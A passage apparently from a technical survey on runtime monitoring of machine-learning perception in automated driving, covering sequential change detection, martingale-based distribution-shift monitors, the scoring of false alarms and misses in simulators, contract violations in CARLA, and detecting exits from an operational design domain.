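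The board concluded that, as the classification changed several times, the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). WLRN (2019) reports that the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was too late to brake safely.

Comparing the number of obstacles that each sensor reported might not have revealed the problem, since both the radar and the lidar had detected her. A rule that allows at most one change of class in five seconds would have raised an alarm at the second change. Comparing her predicted and observed positions could also have raised one, because she was crossing the road rather than moving along it. Either alarm could have made the car slow down and stop relying on its prediction, though neither would have supplied the correct label. According to Fortune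 (2019), Uber told the board that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

### Errors that agree

Consistency checks can't detect an error that all the compared outputs share. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data, which may assign the same wrong label to an object. Temporal rules likewise can't catch a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame, because its outputs are consistent over time.

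Sensors can make the same error far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10,000. But if a quarter of each sensor's misses occur on the same obstacles, for instance in heavy rain, both miss at least one in 400.

Apollo's fusion module computes its list from the three detectors' lists, so half of the 18 tests compare the module's output with one of its inputs. The module therefore adds less redundancy than one might expect from the number of tests. If it repeats a lidar error, the lidar and fusion outputs agree and the test between them passes.

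One remedy is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles, as in the deer scenario, where the radar detected an animal that the camera and lidar missed. Designers can also train detectors on different data. Neither measure guarantees independence, because a scene that is difficult for one detector is often difficult for another.

Other remedies use information beyond the current detections, such as a map or limits on how fast an object can move. To close the gap in the deer alarm, Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that also uses earlier detections, since an animal that has just left the radar's field of view is unlikely to have disappeared. The test only works if some sensor has detected the object at least once.

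## Detecting a change of input distribution in emergency braking

Some assumptions are statistical. Engineers might test a perception network on recorded drives and find that its distance estimate is within 2 m of the true distance in 99% of images. A proof can use this figure, but it applies on the road only while the images there resemble the recorded ones. A single image can't refute a statistical assumption, so a monitor has to collect evidence over a stream of images.

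Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor to detect changes of input distribution in an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead from a camera image twenty times a second. A controller then brakes from an initial speed between 90 and 100 km/h, aiming to stop 1 to 3 m short of the other car. The training images showed light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100, and the network's average error on similar test images was 0.56 m. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 m and the car crashed. The simulated rain changes only the image, not the road's grip, so the crash was due to perception alone.

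### From an image to a p-value

The monitor first gives each image a nonconformity score, a number that is high if the image is unlike the training images. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two scores. The first is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The second is the squared distance between a fixed point and the output of a network trained to map ordinary images close to that point.

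To interpret a score, the monitor compares it with the scores α₁, α₂, … of 2,040 calibration images, which also show light rain but played no part in training. The p-value of a new image with score α is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

p = (number of i with α_i ≥ α) / 2,040

If 102 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is 0.05. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an alarm at every p-value below 0.05 would go off on 5% of ordinary images, or once a second.

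The monitor avoids this by combining N p-values into one number, called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε p_i^(ε−1) dε

For ε = 0.5, each factor in the product is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the result by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. The factor averages 1 over all p-values from 0 to 1, so the product becomes large only if small p-values are unusually common. The integral averages over all values of ε because nobody knows in advance which one will work best.

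The distance version uses the p-values of the latest N images and raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold. The autoencoder version generates N slightly different reconstructions of the current image and computes a p-value for each. For each image, it adds log M to a running sum and subtracts a constant, resetting the sum to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

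### Results of 200 braking runs

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 108 runs with rain of at most 20 and 92 in which the rain gradually increased beyond 20. Rain above 20 counts as the event to detect, whether or not the network's error grew. No setting missed the event in any of the 92 runs. The table gives the two settings that the paper reports for each version and each N.

| Score | N | Faster setting: false alarms | Faster setting: average delay | Slower setting: false alarms | Slower setting: average delay |
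|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 2 of 108 | 0.90 s | 0 | 0.99 s |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0.93 s | 0 | 0.97 s |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 2 of 108 | 0.88 s | 0 | 0.92 s |
| Distance | 5 | 2 of 108 | 0.76 s | 1 of 108 | 1.04 s |
| Distance | 10 | 1 of 108 | 0.72 s | 0 | 0.89 s |
| Distance | 20 | 1 of 108 | 0.60 s | 0 | 0.66 s |

The distance version with N = 20 is the fastest, at about 2 milliseconds per image. The autoencoder version with N = 20 takes 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images.

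These are good results, but the test was small. The one ordinary run the paper shows in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 runs add up to about 13 minutes of driving, which is far too little to establish a rate such as one false alarm an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images, but mention no separate runs for that search. Each run ended at the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes the alarms would have prevented.

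### How short the delay can be

The autoencoder version's running total is a variant of CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a classical procedure for detecting a change. Suppose ordinary readings x₁, x₂, … have the probability density f₀, and from some unknown moment onwards they have the density f₁. CUSUM computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)))

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. For example, ordinary readings might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change might move the mean to 1. The logarithm is then x − 0.5, so readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 produce scores of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6. Before the change, an average reading lowers the score by 0.5 unless it is already at zero. After the change, it raises the score by 0.5.

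A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the correct ones. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes how Gary Lorden made the trade-off precise in 1971. He fixed a minimum for the average time to a false alarm and asked how small the average delay could be in the worst case. When false alarms are rare, the answer is approximately

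delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

where γ is the average number of readings between false alarms. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(f₁/f₀) over readings taken after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence: each reading after the change supplies D units on average, and the limit on false alarms requires ln γ units before an alarm. No monitor can do better than CUSUM by Lorden's criterion, as Moustakides later showed (cited in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026)).

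With ten readings a second and one false alarm an hour, γ is 36,000 and ln γ is about 10.5. For bell curves with equal spread, D is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives D = 0.5. The delay is then about 10.5/0.5 = 21 readings.

| Shift in standard deviations | Average time between false alarms | Delay in readings | Delay in seconds | Distance at 20 m/s |
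|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 5 | 0.5 | 10 m |
| 1 | 1 hour | 21 | 2.1 | 42 m |
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 84 | 8.4 | 168 m |
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 35 | 3.5 | 70 m |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay, but making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens it by only two thirds. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so these figures could be off by a few readings. In the opening proof about the braking car, the obstacle might first come into view at just over 44 m. If the images changed at that moment, the car would cover almost all of that distance before the alarm.

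### When nobody knows what the change will look like

CUSUM requires f₁, but engineers can't write down the distribution of images that they have never seen. A test martingale doesn't need it. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the p-value of each new image. The bets are fair as long as nothing has changed, which means that the expected wealth after a bet equals the wealth before it:

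M₀ = 1, M_t ≥ 0, E[M_{t+1} | the past] = M_t

Multiplying the wealth by 0.5/√p after each image is a bet of this kind. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

If the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the drive. If many gamblers played, each stopping on reaching 100, and more than 1% of them got there, their average wealth would exceed the 1 they started with, which is impossible with fair bets. At the start of a drive, three consecutive images with p-values of 0.01 are enough to raise an alarm, because each multiplies the wealth by 5, bringing it to 125.

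Ordinary statistical tests don't have this property. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recomputed a textbook bound with a 10% error rate each time new data arrived. The probability that the bound had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

The gambler gradually loses money while the input distribution stays the same, which delays detection of a later change. At ε = 0.5, an ordinary image typically multiplies the wealth by about 0.82, so one unit shrinks to about four billionths of a unit after 100 such images. The gambler then needs 15 images with p-values of 0.01 to reach 100, instead of three. Averaging over ε slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

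A monitor can solve this by starting a new gambler at every image and adding up their wealth. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, but the guarantee becomes weaker. If the alarm threshold is c, a false alarm will come eventually, but the average time until it does is at least c readings. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 36,000 makes that average at least an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos set their thresholds by trial instead, so neither guarantee covers their alarms.

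### Consecutive images resemble one another

The p-values are independent only if the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same images is equally likely. Video frames are not exchangeable, because each looks much like the one before. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that over a long sequence their martingale would keep growing even in light rain. They therefore use only the latest few images, and argue that images so close in time differ mainly by random noise.

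The paper's results cast doubt on this argument. One setting of the distance version combines 20 images and has a threshold of 16, so M must exceed e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million. If the p-values were independent, the probability of a false alarm would be at most 1 in 8.9 million at any one image, and below 0.2% across all of the roughly 15,000 images in the ordinary runs. The monitor nevertheless raised a false alarm in one of the 108 runs. The more likely cause is an unusual object that stayed in view for a second and lowered all 20 p-values at once. Another possible cause is that an image with a higher score than all 2,040 calibration images gets a p-value of 0, which makes M infinite unless the software sets a minimum p-value.

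The autoencoder version has the same problem within a single image. If an ordinary image is among the strangest 1%, all ten of its reconstructions may have p-values near 0.01, and at ε = 0.5 the product would then be almost 10 million. In one ordinary run, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reproduced poorly caused such a spike.

Engineers could use only images far enough apart in time to be nearly independent, but this slows detection. If the images are one second apart, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 16 seconds for a shift of one standard deviation, because the monitor needs almost as many readings as before and receives them a tenth as often.

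Even with independent images, comparing each new one with the same calibration set makes the p-values dependent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate this effect exactly. Nine calibration scores divide the number line into ten intervals. The first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the top interval. If it does, the chance for the second rises to 2 in 11, because the first result suggests that this interval is wide. In general, with n calibration scores, the t-th new score lands in interval j with probability

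(1 + number of earlier new scores in j) / (n + t)

Ville's inequality again applies if the gambler bets against these probabilities instead of treating the p-values as independent. The older alternative is to add new images to the calibration set, but *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that images from after the change then enter the set and make later images look normal.

Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed calibration set limits what any monitor can detect if the monitor's false-alarm guarantee must hold for every distribution. With 20 calibration scores, a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and a shift of half a standard deviation, a monitor has at most a 72% chance of detecting the shift, even if it runs forever. More new images don't help, because the uncertainty is about the distribution before the shift. With 2,040 independent scores,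 the limit on detection matters only for tiny shifts, of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. But Cai and Koutsoukos collected their calibration images from simulated runs, so the number of independent scores is probably much smaller.

### The car's own driving changes the images

If the network overestimates the distance, the car brakes late and gets close to the obstacle at high speed. The camera then records views that never occur in a normal run. A new controller could have a similar effect even if the weather stayed the same. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful the assumption of exchangeability remains in a related case, where a model keeps learning during operation and produces the scores that its monitor tests.

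Three methods from 2026 avoid exchangeability by testing a statement about the next step given everything that has happened so far. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a function B of the system's state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If B doesn't increase on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most its starting value, so a start at 0.02 guarantees safety with a probability of at least 98%. The monitor bets that B will increase:

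M_t = ∏ (1 + λ (B_{s+1} − B_s))

The stake λ may depend on the past, but it must be small enough that no factor becomes negative. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the data no longer support the certificate and doesn't predict an accident. When they connected the monitor to a predefined intervention on a simulated robot, fewer runs ended unsafely.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. The design-time certificate proves that the robot will still reach its target. With a stake of 0.5, each slip multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier at this slip rate is exactly 1. On a slope where half of the steps are slips, the wealth grows by about 10% per step in the long run and goes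 from 1 to 100 in about 50 steps.

The third method, from *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026), tests a model that gives ranges of probabilities. In the paper's example, the model gives an agent's moves a 65% to 85% chance of success. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure can't make money on average within this range, since even at 85% the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the success rate to 95%, the same bet gains 6.5% per move on average.

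All three methods work even when the controller influences what happens next, because the test takes the past into account. But they check conditions on quantities the monitor can observe, such as a robot's position, and the braking car, like the taxiing aircraft, gets those quantities from the network in question.

### Harmful and harmless changes

The wind in this example makes the agent's moves to one side more reliable, yet it causes an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos also found that a change can cause an alarm without causing harm in a second test, where black lines painted on the road misled a network that steers directly from images. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs with painted lines, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. If an alarm counts as correct only when the car crashes, 36 of the 105 alarms were false.

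Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for an increase in errors, not for a change in the images. Their method computes an upper bound U on the network's error rate from labelled calibration data. During operation, it computes a lower bound L_t on the current error rate and updates it with each new result. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that engineers are willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising an alarm without such an increase is at most a chosen δ, even if conditions keep drifting, provided the readings are independent. The bounds add some caution. With 1,000 calibration examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate in one simulation, so with a tolerance of 5 points the monitor needed evidence of an increase of about 7.5.

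They tested the method on corrupted images of handwritten digits. Of three kinds of corruption, only shifting the digits within the image consistently increased the error rate beyond the tolerance, although it looks like the mildest kind to a person. In a second test, they added fog at three strengths to photographs of objects. A classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the densest fog consistently made the sets miss the right label more often than tolerated.

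*WATCH* instead adjusts the calibration set when a separate monitor detects that the inputs have changed. The software estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and weights the calibration examples accordingly. If rainy images are now three times as common, each rainy calibration image counts three times as much in the p-value. An alarm follows only if the scores still look unusual after this correction. In a test with brightened images, an unweighted martingale raised an alarm at a very mild change, but the weighted one did so only when the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images. Heavy rain would still cause an alarm if the calibration set had no images of it, because weighting only changes how much the existing images count.

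Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly their monitor and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas detect harmful changes. On three data sets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, their monitor took 116 to 190 readings on average, and the other method took 537 to 803. Prinster and colleagues found that their original theorem was wrong and added the condition that the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Video from a moving car doesn't meet this condition, because the next image depends mostly on the last one.

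### Missing labels

Both methods need the ground truth for at least some inputs, which the car lacks while driving. After it has stopped, it could reconstruct the earlier distances from its wheel speed, but this is too late for that stop.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model, and sets the threshold so that imperfect estimates don't cause too many false alarms. The method worked on several real data sets. However, if heavy rain impairs the second model in the same way as the first, the estimated errors will stay low and there may be no alarm.

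Even if the car learned of every large distance error immediately, the monitor would take too long to detect small increases in the error rate. Suppose the distance estimate is initially wrong by more than 2 m in 1% of images. With ten independent readings a second and one false alarm an hour, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of 7 seconds if this rate jumps to 10%. If it doubles to 2%, the delay is about four and a half minutes, in which a car at 20 m/s travels more than 5 km.

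### Between the change and the alarm

The measured figure of 99% no longer applies after the images change. The error rate may still be 1%, but it could be as high as 100%, in which case all 21 estimates made during a 2.1-second delay would be wrong. The bound on false alarms from Ville's inequality doesn't limit these errors, because it covers only drives on which nothing changes. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Lorden's formula gives only the average delay for a known kind of change, so a single delay can be much longer.

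The 99% figure may change very little as a long-run average. If the images change once every ten hours of driving and the car stops using the network 2.1 seconds later on average, the affected time is about 0.006% of driving time. Even if every estimate in that time is off by more than 2 m, 98.99% of all estimates are still within 2 m. This average is useful for comparing designs, but a high average does not protect a pedestrian who steps out during those two seconds.

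A proof that covers this interval must assume that the network could output anything until the alarm. At 20 m/s, the average delay adds 42 m to the car's stopping distance. CUSUM also estimates when the errors began, using the last moment its score was zero, so the car's software can discard the distances it has recorded since then.

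## Counting false alarms and misses in simulated driving

Because many changes in the images are harmless, engineers who want to know whether a monitor warns of accidents have to score it against system failures. Such failures are rare on the road, so most researchers produce them in a simulator. Stocco and Calzana (2019) did this in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* for a monitor called SelfOracle, which appeared at a conference in 2020. They counted it as a failure when the car left the road or hit something.

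### SelfOracle's score and threshold

The test cars drove in the Udacity simulator at up to 30 mph. A neural network computed each car's steering angles from camera images. SelfOracle uses only these images. Like one of the emergency braking monitors, it scores each image by how much it differs from an autoencoder's reconstruction. The team trained this autoencoder on images from sunny laps.

To set the threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and sets the threshold so that a fraction ε of the fitted distribution lies above it. In the paper's example, the distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, so the mean score is 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%. SelfOracle averages the latest few scores before comparing them with the threshold,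 so a single odd image has little effect.

### Which alarms count

The team ran 72 simulations, covering three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was normal sunshine, and the others added a day/night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a combination. They ran the monitor afterwards on the recorded images, which they divided as follows:

| Stretch of driving | Length | Alarm | No alarm |
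|---|---|---|---|
| Normal window | 30 images, about 3 s | False alarm | Correct |
| Anomalous window | 30 images, about 3 s | Correct | Miss |
| Reaction period, up to the failure | 50 images, over 4 s | Not scored | Not scored |
| Healing period, after the failure | 60 images, over 5 s | Not scored | Not scored |

The reaction period leaves time to respond, so an alarm one second before a crash does not count as correct. An alarm ten seconds before a crash counts as false, because it comes before the anomalous window. The team counted consecutive false alarms as one, since the car would already be responding to the first.

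The table gives the results of 2020 for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions.

| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in normal windows, sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False alarms in normal windows, altered light or weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct, altered light or weather | 28% | 32% |

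The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but the results pair it with the 4.6%.

Stocco and Calzana report predicting failures up to 6 seconds ahead, with hardly any loss of accuracy as they lengthened the reaction period. They advise caution because the altered tracks looked unusual almost everywhere. The monitor may have detected the bad weather, present long before the car left the road, rather than the approaching failure.

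### How the ranking changed

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, argued that a monitor should use information from inside the steering network. Their monitor computes an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. One version scores how much this map changes from one image to the next. About a third of the 349 failures in the test set came from bad weather, and the rest came from steering networks that the team had deliberately made faulty and tested in sunshine.

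They compared the monitors by the F₃ score, which combines the share P of alarms that are correct with the share R of failures predicted, and gives R more weight:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, repeated the comparison on the same three benchmarks and added deep ensembles. An ensemble is several steering networks trained from different random starting points, and its score is how much their steering angles disagree. The table gives average F₃ scores in percent for windows one, two and three seconds before a failure.

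| Comparison | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Ensemble of 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, mean score in each window | 39 | 61 | not tested |
| 2022, highest score in each window | 57 | 85 | not tested |
| 2024, highest score in each window | 75 | 66 | 94 |

The ensemble clearly performed best, and even an ensemble of five networks scored 90. SelfOracle also overtook ThirdEye, although neither method had changed. Grewal and colleagues matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate, instead of using a fixed 15 images as the earlier work did, and gave every monitor its best threshold. In extreme weather, SelfOracle's score rose from 33 to 92. ThirdEye kept its lead on the faulty networks, at 84 to 57. The images in those recordings look normal, so a monitor that uses only images has little to detect.

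False alarms in these comparisons were counted in a separate sunny simulation for each benchmark, so the ensemble's nearly perfect record on false alarms is based on very little driving.

Two studies from 2026 raise further doubts about both approaches. *Drive the Thoughts* used SelfOracle as a baseline for a newer kind of driving model that also produces written reasoning. SelfOracle flagged 3 of 9 unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 16 of 91 safe ones.

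Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether access to a network's internals helps a monitor detect wrong outputs. Their reference event was a wrong output, such as a planned path more than 2 m off on average. A monitor that used the planner's internal features had an AUC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had an AUC of 0.924, and adding the internal features did not measurably improve it. The result was similar for a network that maps lanes.

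### From images to hours

A false-alarm rate per image is a poor measure of how often a car would brake for no reason. At ten images a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 images, so a rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour if each image counts separately. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions of Baidu's Apollo software in CARLA from the messages between Apollo's modules, with median warning times of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds in two settings. It compares monitors at a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. SelfOracle's rates are per 3-second window. An hour has 1,200 of these windows, so a rate of 4.6% gives about 55 false alarms an hour and 0.2% gives about two.

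These conversions treat every alarm as separate, but false alarms come in clusters. A shadow that stays in view for two seconds can set off 20 alarms in a row but make the car brake only once. The 36 alarms could therefore mean 36 needless stops or only two. Misses can cluster too, so a monitor that flags half of the images before crashes may flag some images before every crash, or all of the images before half of the crashes and none before the rest.

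*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is false if no collision episode occurs during it or in the next 3 seconds. The study used recordings of real drives and four planning networks. A "collision" means that the planned path came within 1 m of where another road user actually went, which happened every 26 to 45 seconds. The best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

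Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, but this can also suppress a correct one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor of the planner's uncertainty had to issue a warning at three consecutive updates before the car would respond. The warning never lasted that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Suppose a car violates one of its assumptions once in 1,000 hours. Its monitor misses 5% of violations and raises one false alarm every 10 hours, which is far better than any rate above. In 1,000 hours it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and 100 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

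0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Eliminating the misses would increase the share of correct alarms only to 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 1,050 hours.

SelfOracle's 28% looks much better because failures were common in the test, with about one anomalous window for every 16 normal ones. On a sunny road with one failure per 1,000 hours, the same monitor at ε = 5% would raise more than 70,000 false alarms for each correct one.

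Low rates are also hard to demonstrate. If false alarms occur independently at a rate r, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, because e^(−3) is about 5%. If one occurs, the total rises to about 4,700 hours. SelfOracle's sunny test had 122,432 images, or about three hours at the stated frame rate. Even with no false alarms, that test would only show a rate below one an hour. Xiong and colleagues had 50 minutes of driving and say that they can't measure such a rate.

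Measuring the miss rate takes even more driving. To show with the same confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of violations, researchers have to see it catch 59 in a row. At one violation per 1,000 hours, this takes about 59,000 hours, so researchers create the violations themselves.

### What an intervention hides

Alarms are harder to score once the monitor controls the brakes. If the car brakes after an alarm and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash, or there may never have been any danger, and the log looks the same in both cases. With a fallback that always works, no failure follows an alarm, so even a perfect monitor appears to raise only false alarms. Misses are still visible, because the fallback doesn't intervene without an alarm.

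**Silent running** avoids this by recording alarms without acting on them, as in the SelfOracle test. On public roads, however, a safety driver will take over when a situation looks dangerous, which again hides what would have happened. Takeovers are most likely when the alarm is correct, so counting every alarm without a crash as false overstates the number of false alarms. Silent running also can't show whether the fallback would have worked.

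**Paired replay** compares the same moment with and without a response. In a replay of recorded traffic, other road users can't react. A driver who would have braked for the car continues along the recorded path, so the replay can show a crash that would not have happened. A simulator can restore the complete state and continue from there, with other road users reacting to the car.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robot arms, using 128,340 restarts. They first checked that a restart without random disturbances reproduced the original run. In one setting, 66 runs had failed, and 14 of them contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued with slight disturbances. At such a moment, failure is a matter of probability, and so is the correctness of an alarm. When the robot could also make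 a scripted recovery movement, the number of such runs rose from 14 to 34, but in other settings this movement lowered the chance of success. The comparison covers only the responses the team tried, and any errors in the simulator would affect it.

The same work calculates when acting on alarms is worthwhile. In an invented example, one run in ten fails, a reset costs 1, a failed run costs 0.3 before it ends, and a successful run costs 0.2. Completing a task without a monitor then costs 0.34 on average, including repeated attempts. A monitor that stops every failure at once saves 10 × 0.3 = 3 per 100 runs. Each false alarm adds 1 for the reset and 0.34 for a new attempt but saves the 0.2 that the interrupted run would have cost, for a net cost of 1.14. The monitor therefore breaks even at 2.6 false alarms in 90 good runs, a rate of 2.9%. For the team's robots, the break-even rate was between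 2.0% and 3.3%, and a monitor tuned to a 5% false alarm rate did worse than never intervening.

**Simulating whole drives** lets every failure happen and shows the effect of the fallback. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to the brakes and ran 1,000 simulated encounters, each with and without the monitor, using the same random seeds. With the monitor, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. But a test in which most runs end in a collision without the monitor favours braking, and it can't show how often the car would stop needlessly on a normal drive. The results also depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

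### Contract violations and crashes in CARLA

A simulator can also show how often a broken contract leads to a failure. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta tested this at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in Italy for *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*. They wrote contracts for a car on a three-lane motorway with two other cars, and used a model checker to prove that the contracts together rule out a frontal crash. Then they checked the contracts on 288 recorded CARLA runs of InterFuser, an existing driving agent, which crashed in 62 of them.

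The perception contract requires the agent to report each car in its true lane, with a distance error of at most 2 m. The control contract requires the agent to brake whenever the estimated gap is no more than the braking distance plus 1 m. The contract for the whole car applies the same rule to the true gap. The last column of the table counts violations during the continuous period of danger just before a crash.

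| Contract | Runs with a violation | Violated just before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 169 | 58 (34%) |
| Control | 127 | 52 (41%) |
| Whole car | 151 | 57 (38%) |

The perception contract failed before 58 of the 62 crashes, so a monitor for it would have missed few of them. But at least 107 of the 169 runs with a perception violation, nearly two thirds, had no crash. If the reference event is a crash, the monitor would raise false alarms in almost half of the 226 runs that ended safely. In the underwater vehicle and mountain car simulations, only 6% and 18% of the runs that violated the assumptions were safe. The difference is partly due to the scoring, which counts a single bad estimate in a run of at least 30 seconds as a violation. A perception error also does no harm if the misplaced car is never in the way.

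The violations do help locate faults. Perception and control both failed before 51 crashes, perception alone before seven, and control alone before one. In the other three crashes, all of the car's contracts held. Each time, another car hit it while changing lanes, and the simulator's crash sensor counted this as a frontal crash.

Goyal and colleagues checked the perception contract against the simulator's ground truth, so a monitor on the road would probably do worse.

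Many of the alarms might also have come too late. In 61 of the 62 crashes, the gap was never longer than the braking distance during the final stretch of danger. This is partly because the stretch is defined to begin when the spare distance is down to 1 m. The calculation also treats the car ahead as stationary, so braking might have prevented some of these 61 crashes. However, InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 m, and at the assumed braking of 4.6 m/s² a car needs that distance to stop from about 49 km/h. Above that speed, an alarm raised as soon as InterFuser detects a stationary car would be too late.

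## Recognising the edge of the operational design domain on public roads

A car on a public road must detect whether the road is wet, closed or full of pedestrians, information that a simulator can report directly. In many countries, the law also requires the car to act when it leaves its ODD. This section therefore uses an exit from the ODD as the reference event. A miss means the car leaves the ODD but drives on as if nothing had changed, and a false alarm means it ends automated driving while still inside the ODD.

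Some parts of an ODD, such as road type and speed limit, are easy to check because a car can look them up on a map. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the first Californian permit for testing cars without a safety driver covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of 65 mph, by day and night. The article also describes the cars as equipped for driving in fog, but a car has to measure the fog to know whether it is too dense.

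### Which conditions a car can observe

| Condition | What senses it | How early | Does the condition impair the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and road type | Satellite navigation, or lidar matched to a map | Minutes ahead, from the planned route | No, though tunnels and tall buildings disturb satellite signals |
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Before the car reaches the limit | Rarely, but slipping wheels give a wrong reading |
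| Time of day | Clock | Hours ahead | No |
| Rain | Windscreen sensor; weather forecasts | On arrival; hours ahead, but only roughly | It degrades cameras and lidar more than the windscreen sensor |
| Fog | Cameras and lidar, through lost contrast or range | At the edge of the fog or inside it | Yes |
| Road friction | Slip between tyre and road; temperature and the look of the surface as hints | Mostly while braking or accelerating | No, but the tyres must slip first |
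| Road closure | Cameras and lidar, through signs and cones; notices from road authorities | Seconds ahead; days ahead for planned work | No, though darkness and other vehicles can hide the cones |
| Absence of pedestrians | The same detectors that must avoid hitting them | When somebody comes into view | Whatever hides a pedestrian also hides the exit |

Instruments can measure position, speed and time almost exactly, as they can the water level in the tank. The car also controls its own speed, so it can avoid ever leaving the operational design domain because of speed.

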